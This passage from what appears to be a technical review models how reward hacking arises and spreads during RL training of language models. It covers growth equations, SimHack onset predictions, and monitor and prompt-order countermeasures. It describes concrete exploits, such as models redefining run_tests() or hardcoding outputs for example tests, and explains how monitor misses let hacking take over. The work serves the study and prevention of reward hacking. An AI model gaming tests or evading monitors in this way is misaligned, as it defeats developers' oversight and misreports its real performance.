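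The standard deviation of the rewards offers a more specific explanation. When every rollout gets the same official score, rewards vary only because of the word, so a trainer that divides by the standard deviation gives the word a large advantage. Variation in official scores increases the standard deviation and shrinks that advantage. This explains the gap between the first three runs and the last two, but not the gap between 38 and 51, because the official score hardly varied in any of the first three runs.

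It may also explain why an extra rule against the letter "v" encouraged using "silver". The rule penalized the word, but it also limited how far the official score could rise. Once that score leveled off, the hidden bonus was the main remaining way to earn more.

Instructions also changed the timing. "Silver" took off at step 64 without any added instruction and at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals. The company suggests that mentioning metals made related words, including "silver", more likely. If so, to explain the 23-step difference, the starting probability of "silver" must have risen about 1.6-fold under the square law, 2.4-fold under the 1.5-power law, or roughly 200-fold with the constant s of the common forest words. Counting "silver" in samples from the untrained model under both prompts would show which estimate is closest.

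The runs gave little early warning of takeoff. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of it, when 34 to 58% of outputs contained "silver". The variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), which always peaks at p = 1/2. Growth is also fastest there under all three laws, so the peak cannot distinguish between them.

### What shared weights change

All these equations give the exploit a single logit, but "a story that contains Tuesday" covers a huge number of texts. Rad and colleagues' full equation accounts for variety within each class of answers by multiplying the growth rate by the sum of two concentration measures, one per class. Each measure is the chance that two answers drawn from the class are of the same kind. If every distinct text counted as its own kind, both measures would be almost zero and no exploit would spread within 100 steps.

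They avoid this problem by grouping texts that follow the same approach. This assumes that rewarding one text also makes similar texts more likely. The planted words support the assumption, since "Tuesday" could hardly have reached 48% of stories if each story's probability had increased separately. Barzdukas and colleagues found similar behavior in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, where training on some questions changed which invented character answered all of them. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained questions and fell from 44% to zero on the others.

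Because behaviors share weights, rewarding an exploit can also change behaviors that earn no reward. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The company suggests that the model switched from fairy-tale stories to more specific adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because copper keys and copper-colored leaves already suit a forest. So "Tuesday" may have spread slowly partly because it needed a different kind of story, not only because it was rare.

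A steady push from related outputs could bring back the logarithmic formula. Suppose that updates to similar text raise the exploit's log-odds by m per step, however rare the exploit is, and that its own rewards add c·p. For a rare exploit, the takeover time is then about

T = (1/m) · ln(1 + m/(c·p0))

If p0 is much larger than m/c, the takeover time is the square law's 1/(c·p0). If p0 is much smaller, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p0, with m replacing s. With c = 1, m = 0.001 and p0 = 0.00001, an exploit would take over in about 4,600 steps, compared with 100,000 under the square law. If m is negative and its magnitude is larger than c·p0, the exploit declines.

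### What the Adam optimizer changes

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The division partly cancels the gradient's size, so an exploit's growth may depend less on its probability than it does in the ordinary equations.

For a rough estimate, suppose that rewarded exploits supply the only gradient and that each has the same advantage. With B rollouts per step, the average gradient is proportional to p, and the average squared gradient is proportional to p² + p/B. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

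dL/dt ≈ s · √(Bp/(1 + Bp))

where s is now the maximum rate. When a step contains several exploits, Bp is well above 1 and the log-odds rise at a nearly constant rate, as in biology. When most steps contain none, the rate is proportional to √p, which leads to the 1.5-power law. If other behaviors produce most of the squared gradient, Adam instead divides by a number that hardly depends on the exploit, and the growth law stays as it was.

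In the forest runs, Bp equals 1 at a probability of about 0.8%, close to the 1% where Prime Intellect's log-linear pattern ended. But the change in the formula is too gradual to explain all the data. When fitted to the two most common of the five words, the formula predicts 26 steps for "ocean", 29 for "copper" and 35 for "Tuesday", while the observed times were 44, 45 and more than 100. If these runs used Adam, that could explain the log-linear pattern among common words, but not how slowly the rare ones spread.

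## Predicting the onset of hacking across repeated runs

The growth equations give a single takeover time for each set of conditions. But two runs with identical settings sample different rollouts, so hacking can take off at different steps. The expected gap between the two onsets depends mostly on how much each rewarded exploit raises the odds of sampling that exploit again.

### How much luck changes the onset

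In the growth-only process, each hit multiplies the exploit's odds by e^δ and nothing lowers them. After k hits, a rare exploit has probability p0 · e^(kδ). The wait for the next hit is then exponential, with a mean of e^(−kδ)/(Bp0) steps and a standard deviation equal to that mean. The waits are independent, so their means add up to the mean takeover time and their variances add up to its variance:

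mean = 1/(Bp0) · 1/(1 − e^(−δ))

variance = 1/(Bp0)² · 1/(1 − e^(−2δ))

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

√((1 − e^(−δ))/(1 + e^(−δ))) ≈ √(δ/2)

We derive this result here, assuming that every exploit rollout is rewarded, the advantage stays constant, other rollouts add no noise, and the exploit starts at a frequency far below one half.

| Gain per hit, δ | Hits needed to make a rare exploit ten times as likely | Standard deviation of takeover time, relative to its mean |
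|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 230 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 22% |
| 1 | 3 | 68% |
| 3 | 1 | 95% |

As with a fixed number of rewards, random variation between runs mostly averages out when many hits are needed. With δ = 0.01, B = 256 and p0 = 0.001, the mean onset time is about 390 steps and the standard deviation is 28.

The relative spread in onset times doesn't depend on the exploit's starting probability, so a rarer exploit takes longer to appear, but its timing is proportionally no less predictable. Batch size does affect the spread, because δ ≈ ηA/B. Using four times as many rollouts per step should halve it.

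Most of the variation arises early. An exploit starting at 0.1% needs nearly 7/δ hits to reach 50%, but the first 1/δ hits take up 63% of the average takeover time.

Rejected exploits add some uncertainty. If X is the change in log-odds from one exploit rollout, accepted or not, and these changes are small, the relative spread becomes

√(E[X²] / (2 · E[X]))

where E denotes an average. With η = 1, B = 256 and q0 = 0.2, this gives 6% for an exploit that the signal always accepts, 7% at an acceptance rate of 60% and 14% at 25%. An exploit that barely gains on average is therefore the hardest to time.

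### A loophole that every run found

*Steering RL Training*, the write-up of a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, describes repeated runs that trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with one loophole, which let the model define its own run_tests() function. Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses hacked or tried to. With 256 rollouts per step, every run without a countermeasure was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. The researchers counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers in a training step.

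Hacking took hold much sooner in these runs than the experiments with planted exploits would suggest. A rate of 0.09% gives an exposure of at most 0.23 rewarded exploits per step. At that exposure, the line fitted by Lyu and colleagues predicts onset near step 1,280. The learning rate was 70 times as high, although the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher learning rate. A relationship between exposure and onset measured in one setup can't be used to predict when onset will occur in another.

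An onset near step 90 implies a δ of about 0.05, or roughly 20 hits before growth becomes fast. This δ predicts a spread of about 15%, which is compatible with a range of 80 to 100 steps. If only some of the early attempts earned a reward, δ and the spread would both be larger.

### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng and colleagues used the same kind of loophole, with nearly the same training settings, to collect a much larger set of runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters in 325 runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order and training settings. The runs contain over 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Deng and colleagues define onset as the point where the hacking rate reaches 50%.

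In 305 runs, the model could overwrite the tests. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code, and a program that passed those examples earned full reward. Deng and colleagues counted such a program as a hack only if it failed all the other tests.

SimHack is the simulator they built from these data. It follows the probabilities of three behaviors (a correct answer, a hack, anything else) separately for each training prompt. The starting values for the test-overwriting problems come from 1,024 responses per prompt, sampled before training. One simulated step works as follows:

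1. The recipe determines which prompts to use and how many rollouts each one gets.
2. For each prompt, SimHack draws the number of rollouts showing each behavior from a multinomial distribution, as if rolling a weighted three-sided die once per rollout.
3. It gives each rollout its reward and converts the rewards into advantages, as GRPO does.
4. Each prompt has fitted numbers that describe how strongly a correct answer or a hack on it affects other prompts. SimHack weights these by the advantages and averages them over the batch.
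5. Each prompt also has fitted numbers for how strongly it responds. Combining the two sets gives a multiplicative coefficient a and an additive change b for every prompt and behavior, including prompts that weren't in the batch.
6. SimHack updates the log-odds. If Δ is the shift that training has produced so far, the next change is proportional to aΔ + b, smoothed over recent steps and scaled by the learning rate.

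Repeating the whole simulation 100 times produces a distribution of onset steps.

Like SimHack, a Wright-Fisher simulation alternates multinomial sampling with a systematic change. But SimHack's sample only changes stored log-odds, so a behavior missing from the sample is not lost.

The additive change b resembles mutation or migration, because it can raise hacking on a prompt that has never produced a hack. It also has to start the process, since Δ is zero at first and the multiplicative term has no effect until Δ changes. The multiplicative term resembles selection less closely, because it amplifies the shift that training has already caused, whereas selection acts on a variant's current frequency.

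The larger difference is that a population geneticist can calculate a sweep from N, s and μ without having observed one, while SimHack requires data from earlier sweeps. Its several thousand values for 992 prompts are fitted to runs in which models have already exploited the same loophole. It therefore cannot make predictions for a new set of prompts or for an exploit that has never spread in a reference run.

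### Accuracy on unseen recipes

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one random prompt order. They then used it to predict the onset of hacking in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, each of which they had run ten times with different random seeds. For comparison, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other.

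| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, seed 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, seed 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts with the most initial hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts with the most initial hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
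| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed onsets, compared with 0.67 for five real runs. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, fewer than three runs of the larger model took, though sampling the starting probabilities adds to SimHack's total.

The row of zeros is for the lower learning rate, where presumably no real or simulated run reached 50% hacking. Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset of any such run, so both methods predicted the onset exactly. Leaving out this recipe raises the average errors to 12.9% and 26.9%.

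A simulator can beat five real runs of the recipe it is predicting because five runs are a small sample. Splitting ten onsets into two halves always puts the halves' medians on opposite sides of the overall median. Predicting with the median of all ten runs would therefore give only about half the error of the five-run method, or roughly 12%. SimHack's 11.3% is about the best result that a test with ten runs per recipe can show. A cautious developer would most want to predict the early end of the distribution, the step by which a fifth of runs are hacking, but SimHack did little better there than five real runs (a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%).

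The errors of the five-run method also indicate how much onsets vary between seeds. If onsets follow a bell curve, the medians of two sets of five runs differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. An error of 26.9% then implies a relative spread of roughly 40%. The spread ranges from about 15% when the easiest prompts come first to over 70% when the most hack-prone prompts come last. The simple formula predicted about 15% for a loophole of this kind.

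More rollouts did not visibly reduce the variation either. The five-run error was 22.3% with 64 rollouts per prompt, almost the same as the average for the two random orders with 16. The formula predicts a spread about a quarter smaller, because going from 16 to 64 rollouts quadruples the batch but also roughly doubles the advantage of a lone success. Ten runs per recipe are too few to rule out a reduction of that size.

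### How hacking spreads between prompts

The formula uses one probability of exploitation for all problems, but the benchmark's training set has 992 problems and each step uses only 16 of them. One pass through the set takes 62 steps, so by step 90 the model has seen most problems once or twice. At the starting rate of 0.09%, only about 3% of problems would produce at least one exploit in 32 rollouts. Hacking could become common this quickly only if rewarding the exploit on one problem also raised its probability on others.

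Tests after training confirm this. In *Steering RL Training*, the trained models hacked 79% of the time on problems outside the training set, even though the researchers had renamed the test function.

The effect is easy to add to the growth equation. Let p_j be the exploit's probability on prompt j, and let M_ij combine how often training uses prompt j with how much a hit there raises the exploit's log-odds on prompt i. Then, as derived here, the log-odds on prompt i rise at the rate

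dL_i/dt = Σ_j M_ij · p_j

If all the M_ij are equal, a single p0, the average probability of hacking, is enough. Otherwise p0 can mislead. Suppose one policy hacks 1% of the time, but only on prompts where the exploit depends on some oddity of the problem and transfers to nothing else. Another policy hacks 0.2% of the time, on prompts where the exploit works everywhere. The second policy will reach a 50% hacking rate first, despite its lower initial rate.

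How hacks are distributed across prompts also affects the advantage each one receives. An average hack rate of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% rate, that 2% of prompts have a 50% rate, or that 1% of prompts always produce a hack. In groups of 16 where honest attempts fail, a typical rewarded exploit has an advantage of about 3.75 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. In the third case, all rewards within each group are equal, so the model learns nothing.

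Unequal influence and an uneven distribution of hacks may help explain why Deng and colleagues did not always see earlier onsets in policies with higher initial hacking rates, though differences in honest success and luck could also explain this. Their runs with visible example tests offer some direct evidence for unequal influence. Most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts, and clear cases of hardcoded answers were much rarer, yet hardcoding eventually took over. One of the prompts that SimHack rated most influential had produced a program that just returned 3, 6 or 580986 for the three example inputs.

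In Prime Intellect's forest-story runs, the starting rate predicted the takeover time fairly well. These runs are not really a counterexample, because every story answered the same request, so the behavior had no other requests to spread to.

Unequal influence could also explain why onsets vary more than the formula predicts. If only one hit in ten matters and the average gain stays at 0.05, each hit that matters has a gain of about 0.5, and the predicted spread rises from 15% to 49%. The true share of hits that matter is unknown, and noise from shared weights probably also contributes.

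How readily hacking spreads depends on the model too. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited the problems about a quarter of the time, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time. The researchers suspect this is why Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in their reinforcement learning runs. Qwen3-4B nevertheless spread one simple exploit across hundreds of problems within 100 steps, so these models seem to apply a known exploit to new problems much more easily than they move on to a new type of exploit.

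Rewards can promote hacking even when no hack is rewarded. In one of the benchmark's setups, a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the training data. Hacking still rose slowly to 0.9%, compared with almost zero when the researchers penalized hacks instead. They noticed that the model kept writing its own test functions next to correct programs. Training continued to reward those responses, which probably sustained the closely related hack.

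Two policies with the same hacking rate may also differ in ways the rate doesn't capture. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes coding models that were trained against flawed tests and asked at intervals whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how someone could exploit the tests. Models that rarely hacked but gave knowledgeable answers were more likely to become frequent hackers later. When sound tests replaced the flawed ones, hacking fell while the answers stayed just as knowledgeable, and hacking returned quickly once the flawed tests came back. Part of that quick return may have a simpler cause, since an exploit that has become rare can still be more common than it was before training.

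### Changing the order of the prompts

If some prompts spread hacking more than others, their order in training should affect when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to screen possible orders and chose four that they had designed by hand to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders. The policies also solved more problems honestly before onset, a relative gain of 4.7%. Across all eight orders, predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

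The size of the delay depends on which prompt orders it is measured against. The four ordinary orders included one that began with the most hack-prone prompts and one that began with the easiest, and the easiest-first order led to early hacking. A developer who already shuffles the prompts might therefore see a delay of less than 96.6%.

Starting with easy problems speeds up hacking, which is somewhat surprising because early honest success should crowd the exploit out. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when the model sees few problems it can solve honestly and an exploit faces little competition. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda, reports that including easier problems in training can decrease hacking. The two findings are compatible if what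 matters is having some solvable problems throughout training.

### Monitors that leave the outcome to chance

A monitor that catches most hacks leaves far fewer hits, so each one matters more. *Steering RL Training* tested several monitors with three seeds each. Some runs subtracted a penalty from the reward of every flagged response, and others screened flagged responses out of the update. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a breakout to 40–60%. Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

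The penalty run that failed had a monitor with 90% accuracy. At the starting rate of hacking, such a monitor would miss at most about one hack every 43 steps, or 4.6 in a 200-step run. If runs averaged that many misses, about 6% would have no more than one and about 10% would have eight or more. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and by about step 100 a fifth of rollouts were hacks.

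By then, hacks earned more on average than ordinary wrong answers. A caught hack earned 0.5 points, the same as a wrong answer, but a missed one earned 3.5, so hacks averaged 0.8. The researchers calculate that raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would lower that average to −0.1, but would also punish wrongly flagged answers more severely.

Screening can fail in a different way, by shrinking the effective batch. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of all responses, including many harmless ones, so each hack that escaped had a larger share of the update. In the formula, a smaller B means a larger δ, which makes takeover faster and less predictable. The researchers saw each of these failures in only one or two runs, and they warn that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion about a countermeasure.

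### Exploits with very different onsets

The onset of hacking varies far more between exploits than between seeds. CHERRL, the training environment introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adds a secret bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever a response has a chosen feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). They defined onset as the point where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result along with the full range.

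| Task and rewarded feature | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
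| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The latest onset came at seven times the step count of the earliest. The researchers ran each combination only once, but even if onset varied by 40% between seeds, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. For the three-part format, changing the threshold alone shifts the measured onset by 142 steps, because that habit spread gradually.

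The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. Features that appeared about equally often in both kinds of response spread early, while self-praise, which was more common in failures, spread late. The researchers suggest that some features spread as a side effect of training on the real task. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a neutral variant spreads because it lies on the same chromosome as a beneficial one. A policy gradient can easily spread features this way because every part of a successful response receives the same advantage.

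However, the comparison doesn't control for how common each feature was at the start, so some late onsets could be due to rarity. The odds ratios also vary with the number of steps included. For the three-part format, the ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps, a negative association, but 1.01 over the first 30, which is essentially no association.

A larger bonus made the onset earlier, but less than proportionally. For particular words on HealthBench, bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 led to onsets at steps 133, 91 and 70. If the gain per hit grew in proportion to the bonus, the onset for the 1.0 bonus would have been near step 40. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably accounts for much of the difference, because a larger bonus also makes the rewards more variable.
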